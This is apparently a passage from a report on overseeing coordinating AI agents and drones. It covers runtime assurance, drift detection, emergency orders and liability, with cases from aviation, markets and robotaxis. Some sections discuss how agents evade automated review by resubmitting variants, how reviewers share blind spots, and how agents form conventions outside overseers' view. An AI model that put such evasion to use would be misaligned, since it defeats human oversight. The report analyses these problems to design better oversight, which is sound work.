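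Few device manufacturers have used the FDA's option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found such a plan for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. The researchers could not identify the reason. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which examines an EU proposal to adopt similar plans, suggests one: a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and makers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate them. This is especially hard when agents invent their own message formats. Writing the plan around properties that the authority can test, as in the table, helps because nobody then has to predict the exact change. Even so, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance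 monitoring* stresses that the FDA's plans are not a general permission for devices to learn by themselves or for manufacturers to replace the model freely.

Changes that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. If each firm has ten optional changes, it can combine them in 1,024 ways, and the two firms together have more than a million combinations, too many for anyone to test. The authority could let only one firm change its software at a time, so that each test involves one new version and one that is already flying.

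### Slowing the change down

A *version lock* prevents an operator from changing approved software until the overseer agrees. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it reaches the market, says that manufacturers generally lock AI-based medical devices after authorisation. It counts more than 1,500 AI-based devices with FDA clearance or authorisation by June 2026. A lock can shorten the review queue by limiting how often new versions are adopted. If the drones may adopt only one new version a week, a single specialist can review every one. The firms can still produce 28 revisions during the week, but the specialist reviews only the combined result.

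A waiting period delays each new version but doesn't reduce how many there are. If every version had to wait five days, the authority would still need 20 specialists to review them all, but a smaller team could use the time to pick out and examine the ones that looked risky.

*Staged release* means giving a new version to a few agents first and extending it to the others if nothing goes wrong. Software companies do this routinely, but it works less well when the new version changes how agents deal with each other. If two of the 40 drones get the new protocol, 76 of the 780 pairs combine an old version with a new one, and only one pair has the new version on both sides. A fault that occurs only when both drones have the new version would rarely show up. The 76 mixed pairs could also have faults that would disappear if every drone used the same version, as when the two language models pulled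 over to opposite sides of the road. The firms could avoid both problems by switching over one district at a time, so that every drone in that district uses the new version and drones with the old version stay out.

Small trials also take a long time to reveal rare faults. Two drones each making 20 flights a day would complete 40 on the first day. If all 40 went well, the fault rate could still be as high as 7 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without a fault, or 75 days. A protocol that changed every six hours would go through 300 versions in that time.

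A lock has its own safety risks. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that a fixed medical model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions change. A locked drone protocol could likewise become outdated as new buildings go up or traffic grows. A lock can also delay an urgent repair. The authority could let firms return to an earlier approved version without a new review, provided that version still works with the other fleet's software.

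Locking the software does not stop agents from developing new conventions as they run. The firms could erase the agents' shared notes every night and restrict the agents to approved message formats. This would remove useful learning along with the harmful kind, and the agents could still change their conventions during the day.

### Handing control to a simpler program

Runtime assurance lets complex software change as often as the operator likes, because a simpler mechanism takes over when danger is near. One version, the *Simplex architecture*, has three parts. An advanced controller flies a drone most of the time, and nobody has to prove it safe. A baseline controller can perform only simple manoeuvres, such as turning right, but engineers have verified it. A decision module switches between the two.

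The module has to switch while the baseline controller can still prevent an accident. Engineers call a state *recoverable* if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from there on. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the recoverable states with a control barrier function, h, which again falls to zero at the edge of danger. Let λ be the most that h could fall before the next check if the agents took the worst possible actions. The switching conditions are:

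- Switch to the baseline controller if h < λ.
- Return to the advanced controller if h > mλ, where m is greater than 1.

For two drones closing at up to 30 metres per second, the manoeuvre in which only one moves aside uses up 134 metres, and the position error adds 20. A simple choice is therefore h = d − 154, where d is the measured distance between them in metres. If the drone checks ten times a second, d can fall by at most 3 metres between checks, so λ is 3 and the drone switches at 157 metres. With m set to 10, it returns to normal control at 184 metres. The gap between the two thresholds stops it from switching back and forth. Each second of delay before the drone responds adds 30 metres to both thresholds, and an overseer on the ground who gets one report a second would have to act earlier still.

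The calculation does not depend on why the advanced controller chose its course, so the firm can replace the coordination protocol without repeating the proof. In the system Mehmood and colleagues designed, each agent runs its own decision module and needs to know its neighbours' positions and speeds, but not their plans. The researchers tested the system on a simulated flock, ground rovers and a small power grid. The safety proof requires every agent to run the system and start in a recoverable state, so it would not cover the 41st drone.

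A later paper, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), replaces advance verification of the baseline controller with checks made while the system runs. It uses no information about the inside of either controller. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. This approach suits an overseer who cannot inspect the firms' software, although someone still has to build the checks into the aircraft.

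Aviation has had a standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, since 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), lists among its benefits that a manufacturer can upgrade an aircraft's complex software after certification with few changes to the approval. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the safety monitor can watch the aircraft's behaviour instead of the software itself. One of their examples is a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves the permitted area, to avoid flying over a populated one.

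The standard also requires that, in every condition where the complex software may operate, the aircraft has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep it safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer must add it or forbid the aircraft to operate in that condition. For example, if the drones' recovery manoeuvre fails in strong wind, the authority should not let them fly in strong wind, even if the advanced controller works well in it.

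Engineers rarely know exactly what a fallback controller can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that simple approximations take little computation to check but tend to underestimate this range, so the fallback controller takes over more often than necessary. Overestimating the range is worse, because the switch then comes too late.

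Having many agents adds another difficulty, because 40 drones that can each be under either controller have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses this kind of count to argue that components should coordinate their switches through agreed contracts. The distributed design avoids having to consider each combination by giving each drone its own share of the duty towards every neighbour, which keeps each pair safe whichever controllers the two are using.

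Some actions by software agents cannot be undone. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but nobody can recall confidential data that an agent has sent to a stranger. The monitor must therefore check irreversible actions before they happen and block any it cannot clear.

### Noticing a change that nobody announced

The authority can ask each firm to declare a hash of its current software and coordination protocol, much as a car carries an RXSWIN, a software identification number. A new hash shows that something changed but not how much, and four declarations a day from each firm would soon become routine. Vehicle regulators have discussed a similar issue, and a working document in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* proposes dropping a requirement to declare every change of software version.

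Hashes cannot reveal conventions that agents develop while running, so the authority also needs to look for changes in how the drones fly. A standard statistical method for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test. Suppose that two drones from different firms normally pass with a smallest gap of 250 metres on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 20 metres. For each encounter t, the authority calculates z(t), the number of standard deviations by which the gap falls short of 250 metres, and updates a running score:

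S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The score starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long run of wide gaps cannot hide a later change. The allowance k, here 0.5, stops small variations from adding up. The authority raises an alarm when the score reaches 5.

| Encounter | Gap | z(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 m | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 226 m | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 238 m | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 218 m | 1.6 | 1.9 |
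| 5 | 234 m | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Every gap in the table is above the 214-metre limit, but the score is already rising. If a new protocol cuts the average gap by one standard deviation, to 230 metres, z averages 1 and the score grows by about 0.5 per encounter. The alarm then comes after an average of about ten encounters. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once every 930 encounters, provided the gaps vary independently and follow a bell curve. Real gaps on a windy afternoon will resemble each other, which makes false alarms more common.

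The test takes longer to detect small or gradual changes. A fall of 5 metres, a quarter of a standard deviation, is less than the allowance, so the score keeps dropping back towards zero and the alarm takes about 140 encounters on average. If the average gap shrinks by 20 centimetres per encounter, the total fall takes 50 encounters to exceed the allowance, and the alarm usually comes by about the 80th. A smaller allowance, k, would catch these changes sooner but would cause more false alarms unless the authority also raised the threshold.

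If the authority updates the normal average too often, drift could become almost impossible to see. Suppose gaps shrink by 5 metres a month and the authority recalculates the average every month. Each month looks nearly normal, but after a year the average gap is 190 metres, well below the limit. The authority should therefore keep the average from the last version it reviewed, and change it only after deciding that a new pattern is acceptable. *AEGIS* notes a related problem in medical regulation, where the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in an AI device's performance because the decline is not a reportable event.

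Comparing the hashes with the flight data can help the authority decide what to look at.

| | Flight pattern unchanged | Flight pattern changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Same hash** | No sign of a change | Ask for logs: the agents may have a new convention, or conditions may have changed |
| **New hash** | Review a random sample of such updates | Stop the release and review the update |

A CUSUM test on gaps will miss changes that don't affect the gaps. If the authority worries that the firms are dividing the town between them, it should run a second test on how often their flights concentrate on opposite sides.

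### Letting AI systems review the changes

An AI system that took an hour to review a revision could keep up with four a day and examine every version instead of one in 20. It could also run thousands of simulated encounters between the old and new protocols, which no human reviewer has time to do. The investigators of the July 2026 incident had to use AI agents to read most of their evidence. Reid and colleagues write that one of the main risks of agents working in groups is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. Automated review is the most direct way to address that risk.

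The main objection is that the reviewer may share the agents' faults, especially if they run on the same model or learned from similar data. Suppose one revision in 100 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. At 120 revisions a month, a dangerous revision gets through about once every eight months. Now suppose half of the dangerous revisions come from a blind spot the reviewer shares. It misses all of those and 10 per cent of the others, so one gets through about every six weeks. Adding a second copy of the reviewer lowers the proportion missed only from 55 per cent to 50.5 per cent, even if the two copies make their other mistakes independently. A reviewer built on a different model would help more, though even models from different developers may share blind spots.

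Agents can also get a bad revision through by trying repeatedly. If the reviewer has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the danger each time, and the agents submit 20 variants of the same change, it has an 88 per cent chance of accepting at least one. This can happen without any intent to evade review, if the software simply keeps proposing changes until one passes. The authority should treat similar submissions as a single request, and send the matter to a person after a few refusals.

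The authority can test the reviewer by slipping in revisions that people have deliberately made dangerous and counting how many it catches. These tests are a poor measure of how well it catches faults that nobody has imagined, so human specialists should also review a random sample of the revisions the system accepts. One specialist can review one in 20. The authority would have to repeat the tests whenever the reviewer's model changed, since Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. The authority should therefore lock the reviewer's version, even if it lets the drones' protocol change freely.

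An AI reviewer is easier to trust when its mistakes can do only limited harm. The authority could let it delay or reject any revision but approve only those within the range that people have already accepted. It could also bar the reviewer from changing the separation minimum or the baseline controller. For some changes, the authority could require the reviewer to supply a mathematical proof that a small, separate program can check. The program would then reject a false proof even if the reviewer had missed the error, but the authority would still have to check that the proof covered the right property.

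## Stopping or redirecting a group without making things worse

Even careful review misses some faults, so the authority may have to give the drones an order in flight without knowing what they have agreed. Suppose drones 7 and 22 are approaching head-on and each is about to turn right, as the rule requires, so they would miss each other without intervention. An official who sees two converging dots tells drone 7 to turn left. Drone 22 still turns right, so both move to the same side and collide.

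### The Überlingen collision

Two aircraft collided in much this way on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo plane was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany, where a control centre in Zurich managed the airspace.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident bureau (BFU), describes a control room with few working safeguards. One controller was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, which managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode that lacked the on-screen warning he would otherwise have received about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone line was off and the backup was faulty,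 so a controller in Karlsruhe who had noticed the danger could not get through.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, the two systems coordinate, and according to FlightGlobal, one instructs its crew to climb while the other instructs its crew to descend. The Zurich controller could not see these instructions.

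| Seconds before the collision | In the aircraft | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | |
| 43 | | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down just as its TCAS advises a climb. The Boeing's TCAS advises a descent, and its crew obeys | |
| 29 | The Tupolev's crew acknowledges the order | The controller repeats the order to descend |
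| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio | The controller does not take in the report, which overlaps a call from the Airbus |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on board died, 69 of them in the Tupolev.

The Tupolev's copilot said that TCAS was advising a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The wording of their operations manual favored the captain's view, since it gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Meanwhile, the controller saw that the Tupolev had begun to descend, believed he had resolved the conflict and turned back to the Airbus.

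According to the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, the controller's order would still have averted the collision if TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had not reacted. TCAS would have sent the aircraft in opposite directions if both crews had followed its advice. The crews died because one followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

### Which instruction takes priority

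In October 2002 the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, require pilots to follow TCAS advice even if a controller says the opposite before, during or after it. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advice. The only exception is where following it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO adopted this order of priority, as the pilot-training site Code7700 notes. Once a pilot reports TCAS advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

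The controller's duty begins only when he or she knows about the advice. *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007), from the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, estimated that controllers of high-altitude traffic learn of it from the pilot after 30 seconds on average. EUROCONTROL therefore studied whether to send the advice to controllers' screens automatically. In its model, a controller would then know within nine seconds in 95 per cent of cases.

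EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) describes a first experiment in which 30 controllers from ten centres watched replayed traffic situations with the advice displayed. Most saw clear benefits, but they could not intervene in the replays, so the experiment measured their opinions more than their performance. In a second experiment, twelve controllers handled simulated traffic, sometimes with the display and sometimes without. In 48 runs they gave two orders that contradicted TCAS, both without the display, but EUROCONTROL considered two cases too few to support a conclusion. The display improved controllers' understanding of the conflict but may have drawn their attention away from other aircraft.

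A separate safety assessment predicted a net benefit if designers met certain requirements, but could not quantify it. It also identified problems that would be hard to eliminate, such as false alerts and displays that don't match what the pilot says. Controllers' legal responsibility was also unclear. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports that later simulations were inconclusive about safety and the best procedure.

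The timing at Überlingen suggests why a display cannot replace a priority rule. The controller gave his first order seven seconds before TCAS issued its advice, so no display could have prevented it. He repeated the order seven seconds after the advice, and a display that takes up to nine seconds might have been too late. The BFU doubted that he could have worked out a safe instruction in the time left even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending. Under a clear rule giving TCAS priority, the Tupolev's crew could have ignored him and climbed.

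The rule works only if crews obey it. Near Bern in June 2011, a crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation reposted by the forum user Squawk7777 (2013).

### Priority for the drones

Once two drones in the town are close, their published avoidance manoeuvre, in which both turn right, should take priority over the authority's orders. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft, deserves priority because regulators know what it does and both aircraft carry a compatible version. The authority should be free to overrule the drones' other agreements. A private bargain over which firm uses a corridor first, for example, has neither advantage.

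The authority also needs to know when to stop giving individual orders. Suppose an order takes five seconds to reach a drone and take effect. Two drones closing at 30 metres per second cover 150 metres in that time, and they must begin their own manoeuvre while still at least 214 metres apart. The authority should therefore not order either drone to turn once they are less than 364 metres apart.

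The authority can avoid much of the problem by stating a boundary instead of a manoeuvre. "Stay out of the market square until 10:15" lets the drones work out how to comply, using agreements the authority cannot see, whereas "Drone 7, turn left" makes that decision for them. A boundary order is also safer if only some drones receive it. If 30 of the 40 receive an order to stay out of the square, those 30 keep out and the other ten fly as before, so the square is still emptier than it was. But if the authority orders every drone to climb 20 metres and only 30 receive the order, those 30 may hit the other ten as they climb.

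### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

Stock and futures exchanges can intervene more simply, by halting trading for everyone. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated and published their conclusions in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

The sharpest fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 contracts using a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

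By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. According to the regulators, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), traders who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold more than 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to increase them had bought only about 50,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that these were 13 and 10 times the amounts for the same period on the three previous days.

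At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The original selling program kept selling until 2:51, as prices rose, so the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, without anyone having to find and stop the seller.

Staff slides from SEC and CFTC (2010) date the rebound from the pause, but a single recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

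The pause also covered only the futures. A second crisis was beginning in individual shares, where many firms' own systems had automatically stopped trading. The regulators observed that firms commonly use such pauses, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*. A firm that stops trading on its own protects itself and does little harm to the market, but few buyers remain when many stop at once. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The drone authority could face a similar problem if one firm's drones stopped in mid-air for safety and blocked the other firm's drones from leaving.

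### Price bands

The SEC soon announced that it was working with exchanges to limit how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. The later system, *limit up, limit down*, began in 2013 and blocks trades outside a band around a reference price, normally the average over the previous five minutes.

| Shares, by the previous day's closing price | Width of the band on each side |
|---|---|
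| Large companies and some exchange-traded funds, above $3 | 5% |
| Other shares above $3 | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

If a large company's reference price is $40 at noon, its shares can trade only between $38 and $42. If the lowest offer to sell stays at $38 for 15 seconds without attracting enough buyers, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The price bands for large companies are twice as wide in the last 25 minutes of the day.

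In a market, a price band immediately blocks trades at absurd prices, and trading pauses only if the pressure lasts. An overseer could do the same with agents that share a database, by refusing requests above a limit and suspending the group only if the excess continues.

### Whether pauses calm markets

People who expect a pause have a reason to act before it starts. A shareholder who fears being unable to sell later may sell now, which pushes the price towards the limit that triggers the pause. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

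In January 2016, a new rule in China stopped stock trading for 15 minutes if the main index of large companies fell by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7 per cent. On 7 January the index hit the first limit soon after the opening. The two limits were close together, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell before the market closed. When trading resumed, the index reached the second limit within minutes, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

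More systematic evidence comes from Taiwan, where individual shares were subject to a daily price limit of 7 per cent. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. Panic selling is therefore not a sufficient explanation on its own.

The US experience in March 2020 was more favourable. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 triggered a 15-minute pause on four days, and the second limit was much further away, at 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and market participants concluded that the pauses had calmed trading without causing harm. But its members had designed or used the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the pauses.

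The evidence therefore supports short pauses with widely spaced limits more than pauses in general. It also counts against rewarding those who act first. If the authority closes a corridor whenever ten drones are inside, the firms may send drones in early to avoid being shut out, and so cause the crowding that closes it. The authority can weaken this incentive by readmitting drones in the order of their filed plans instead of by arrival.

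A market also has an advantage over the town, because a paused drone keeps using up its battery. Pausing trading in a share delays its owner and may cost them money, but the share needs no energy in the meantime.

### When every vehicle needs help at once

A fallback state that works for one agent may fail when hundreds enter it at once. Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire helped cut power to about a third of San Francisco. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the company had about 1,000 cars in the city.

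Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm the safest choice. On the day of a large outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

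Waymo disclosed at a hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people were available at any one time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each request took a minute and 100 cars a minute asked for help, the staff could answer only 70 of them and the queue would grow by 30 cars every minute. A car joining the queue after 20 minutes would wait more than eight minutes. These request rates are invented, but they show how a modest overload can turn a brief check into a long blockage.

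Most of the cars pulled over and parked, but 63 stopped in intersections, according to testimony at the hearing. CBS News attributes these stops to the loss of the mobile network, while Waymo blames the backlog of requests. Both may have contributed. The cause matters to an overseer because more staff would shorten a queue but could not help a car without a connection.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the cars were blocking each other. Freeing one might require moving another first, which is difficult if the operator handles each car separately. He also argues that stopping in a live traffic lane should not count as a safe fallback. It might be acceptable for one car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous for dozens in a city that needs its roads clear for fire engines. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood said that stalled cars had obstructed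 emergency vehicles on their way to the substation (SFist, *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing*, 2026).

Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that city officials struggled to reach Waymo and that one spent nearly an hour on hold. Police had to help clear cars at at least four intersections. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

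In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the fault lay with regulators, who had required a mobile connection when the cars could have pulled over without one. All three views could be right, since a city may need cars that can park by themselves and staff who can help any that can't.

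### California's emergency orders to fleets

*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes rules that California adopted in April 2026. A local emergency official can send a company an electronic order closing an area to its driverless vehicles, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The company must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, can restrict the size of a company's fleet, where and how fast its vehicles drive, and in what weather.

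The order sets a boundary and leaves the routes to the company, which is sensible when the official cannot see how the cars coordinate. But the two minutes apply to the company's message, not the cars' departure. If 100 cars are inside the area and the only open street can take ten a minute, clearing them will take ten minutes once they can start to move. The official should therefore close the area early, or order only some of the cars out and let the rest park off the road.

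The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. An order to leave would not have moved those cars. The mayor took the matter up with the state, according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026).

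### Landing 40 drones

Suppose the authority has to clear the sky over the town, and that there are 12 landing spots. Each drone occupies a spot for 90 seconds while it descends, lands and is carried away. If N is the number of drones, k the number of spots and s the time each drone needs, the total time is:

T = ⌈N/k⌉ × s

The brackets mean the result is rounded up, because a partly filled round takes as long as a full one. For the 40 drones, 40/12 is 3.33, so they need four rounds of 90 seconds, or six minutes. Twelve drones land in each of the first three rounds and four in the last.

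If any drone might be last, every drone must keep at least six minutes of battery in reserve. This assumes that the first 12 are already above their spots. If the furthest drones must first fly 1.5 kilometres at 15 metres per second, the authority should add 100 seconds. The 28 drones that wait during the first round also need space, about 1.3 square kilometres if they are all at one height and 214 metres apart on a square grid.

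Losing two spots makes no difference, because the remaining ten can still handle 40 drones in four rounds. Losing three adds a round and raises the reserve to seven and a half minutes. The authority should plan for fewer spots than it has, because a drone that breaks down on landing will block one.

The firms could keep smaller reserves if they disclosed each drone's battery level and the authority landed the drones with the least charge first. Every drone would still need at least 90 seconds of reserve, but only 28 would need at least three minutes, 16 would need at least four and a half, and four would need the full six.

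### Choosing an order

The authority could slow the drones, hold them where they are, isolate one drone or firm, or stop the flights altogether.

| Order | When it helps | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Danger is growing, but the drones still respond normally | A drone that slows alone may be hit from behind |
| Hold | The authority needs time to find out what is wrong | Batteries run down while the drones wait |
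| Isolate | One drone or one firm is causing the trouble | Others may still rely on what it agreed to do |
| Stop | Continuing is more dangerous than ending every flight | All the drones may head for the same landing spots |

Slowing is usually the best first step because it is easy to reverse and disturbs few agreements. If the drones slow from 15 to 10 metres per second, the separation they need when meeting head-on falls from 214 metres to about 149, so drones already 214 metres apart have 65 metres to spare. To slow a single-file line, the authority should start with the rear drone and work forward, so that each drone slows before the one ahead of it and the gaps can only widen. To clear a line, it should start at the front, because the drones behind cannot move until the first has gone.

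A hold needs a time limit. If every drone has ten minutes of reserve and landing them all takes six, the hold can last no more than four minutes. The authority should include that limit in the order, so that the drones begin landing even if nobody remembers to release them.

Isolation is useful against a single faulty drone, but the authority has to tell the other drones that it has isolated it. If drone 7 has promised to give way to drone 22 and the authority then cuts drone 7 off from the group, drone 22 may still expect drone 7 to move. All the other drones should treat drone 7 as uncooperative and keep 214 metres from it, even if the authority had allowed a separation of 175 metres before.

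When the authority stops every flight, it should order the drones down in groups of 12 while the rest hold. Drones with low batteries should land first, unless another drone is blocking their way. A drone that is avoiding a collision should finish that manoeuvre before it follows the order. The authority can watch the drones' positions to see whether each group is landing before it calls the next.

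### If the order never arrives

An emergency that makes an order necessary may also cut the connection, as when the power failure in San Francisco cut off some phones. A drone that waits for permission to land could then wait until its battery dies.

One remedy is to make permission to fly expire unless the authority keeps renewing it. For example, a drone that receives no renewal for ten seconds could enter its fallback state. A shorter period would cause needless landings whenever the signal dropped briefly. But if a network failure cuts off all 40 drones at once, they will all enter that state together, and an instruction to land at the nearest spot would send them into each other.

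Each drone's operating plan should therefore assign it a landing spot and a round in advance. If the drones are numbered from 1 to 40, drone 7 could land at spot 7 in the first round and drone 22 at spot 10 in the second. If the rounds repeat every six minutes by satellite time, the drones can land in turn without any messages. A drone that has just missed its turn waits almost six minutes and then needs 90 seconds to land, so its battery reserve must cover seven and a half minutes plus the ten seconds of silence. That is about 100 seconds more battery than it would need if it could depend on a working network. Drones would also need a backup clock in case the satellite signal failed too.

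### Orders to software agents

A hold is often safer for software agents than for drones, which can fall out of the sky when suspended. An infrastructure owner can also enforce the hold at the service by refusing new bookings or payments, which is better than sending the agents an instruction to stop. During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the agents used words such as HOLD and STOP among themselves, so an overseer's message on the same board might have looked like another agent's opinion.

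Suspension can still leave work half done. Suppose one booking agent cancels a drone's landing pad because a second agent has agreed to reserve a better one. If the overseer suspends the agents between those two steps, the drone has no pad. Before the hold takes effect, the service should therefore let the agents finish or undo any linked steps they have started, at least if those steps are within the approved plan. Other agents may also keep repeating unanswered requests and overload the service when it reopens. The owner can readmit them in groups, as Waymo returned its cars in waves.

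The landing calculation applies wherever agents hand their work to people. Under the operating plan suggested earlier, the two firms could run 24 booking agents, which keep existing bookings for 30 minutes if coordination fails. Suppose six employees take over, and each needs 15 minutes to sort out one agent's bookings. They will need an hour to deal with all 24 agents. After 30 minutes they will have dealt with 12, and the other 12 agents' bookings will lapse. To prevent this, the firms must hire more people, keep the bookings for longer or run fewer agents.

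The priority rule from aviation is harder to apply to groups of software agents, which have no common, tested equivalent of TCAS. An overseer therefore has little reason to let the agents' private agreements outrank its order. It should choose orders that remain safe whatever the agents have agreed, such as an order to take on no new commitments but honour existing ones.

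## Liability when no single agent can be blamed

Suppose drones 7 and 22 collide over the market square despite every limit, and the wreckage damages a shop. The shopkeeper wants compensation, and the authority wants the firms to take more care. Both goals normally depend on *attribution*, establishing which agent caused an outcome and which operator answers for it. When agents coordinate out of sight, attribution can fail, and a more thorough investigation will not always help.

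### Why investigators may not find a cause

Records are often incomplete, and the gaps grow when agents pass work to other companies' agents. On the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan describes a chain in which Company X's agent hands a task to Company Y's agent, which calls on Company Z's. No person chose that combination, and the company that deploys the first agent may not know that the others took part. She writes that most such systems do not keep the records of each handover that a court would need.

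Even good records may not show which step was decisive. The investigators of the Überlingen collision could time events to the second, yet none of the failures they found explains the deaths by itself. Suppose drones 7 and 22 in the town approach each other head-on, neither turns right, and they collide. If either had turned at 214 metres, they would have passed 30 metres apart, so each firm can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the collision.

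Sometimes no single agent's action determines whether harm occurs. Suppose 40 operators each run one software agent, and all the agents use a database that can handle 1,000 requests a second. Each agent sends 30 requests a second, and the database fails under the total load of 1,200. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Here it would have, because removing any one agent would still have left a load of 1,170. No operator's conduct therefore counts as a cause under this test, although together the operators caused the failure.

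In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out that auditors may find a collusive outcome but be unable to trace it to a particular agent or training decision. It may also be almost impossible to prove whether a language model intended to coordinate or found a profitable pattern by accident.

An overseer can avoid part of the problem by penalising conduct, whether or not it caused the harm. The position reports show that neither drone turned right, so if the rules required both to do so, the authority can fine both firms without deciding who caused the collision. The database owner can do the same with a cap of 25 requests a second. But nobody writes such rules for harms that nobody foresaw, and in those cases the overseer may have only the outcome as evidence.

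### Charging every operator for the whole harm

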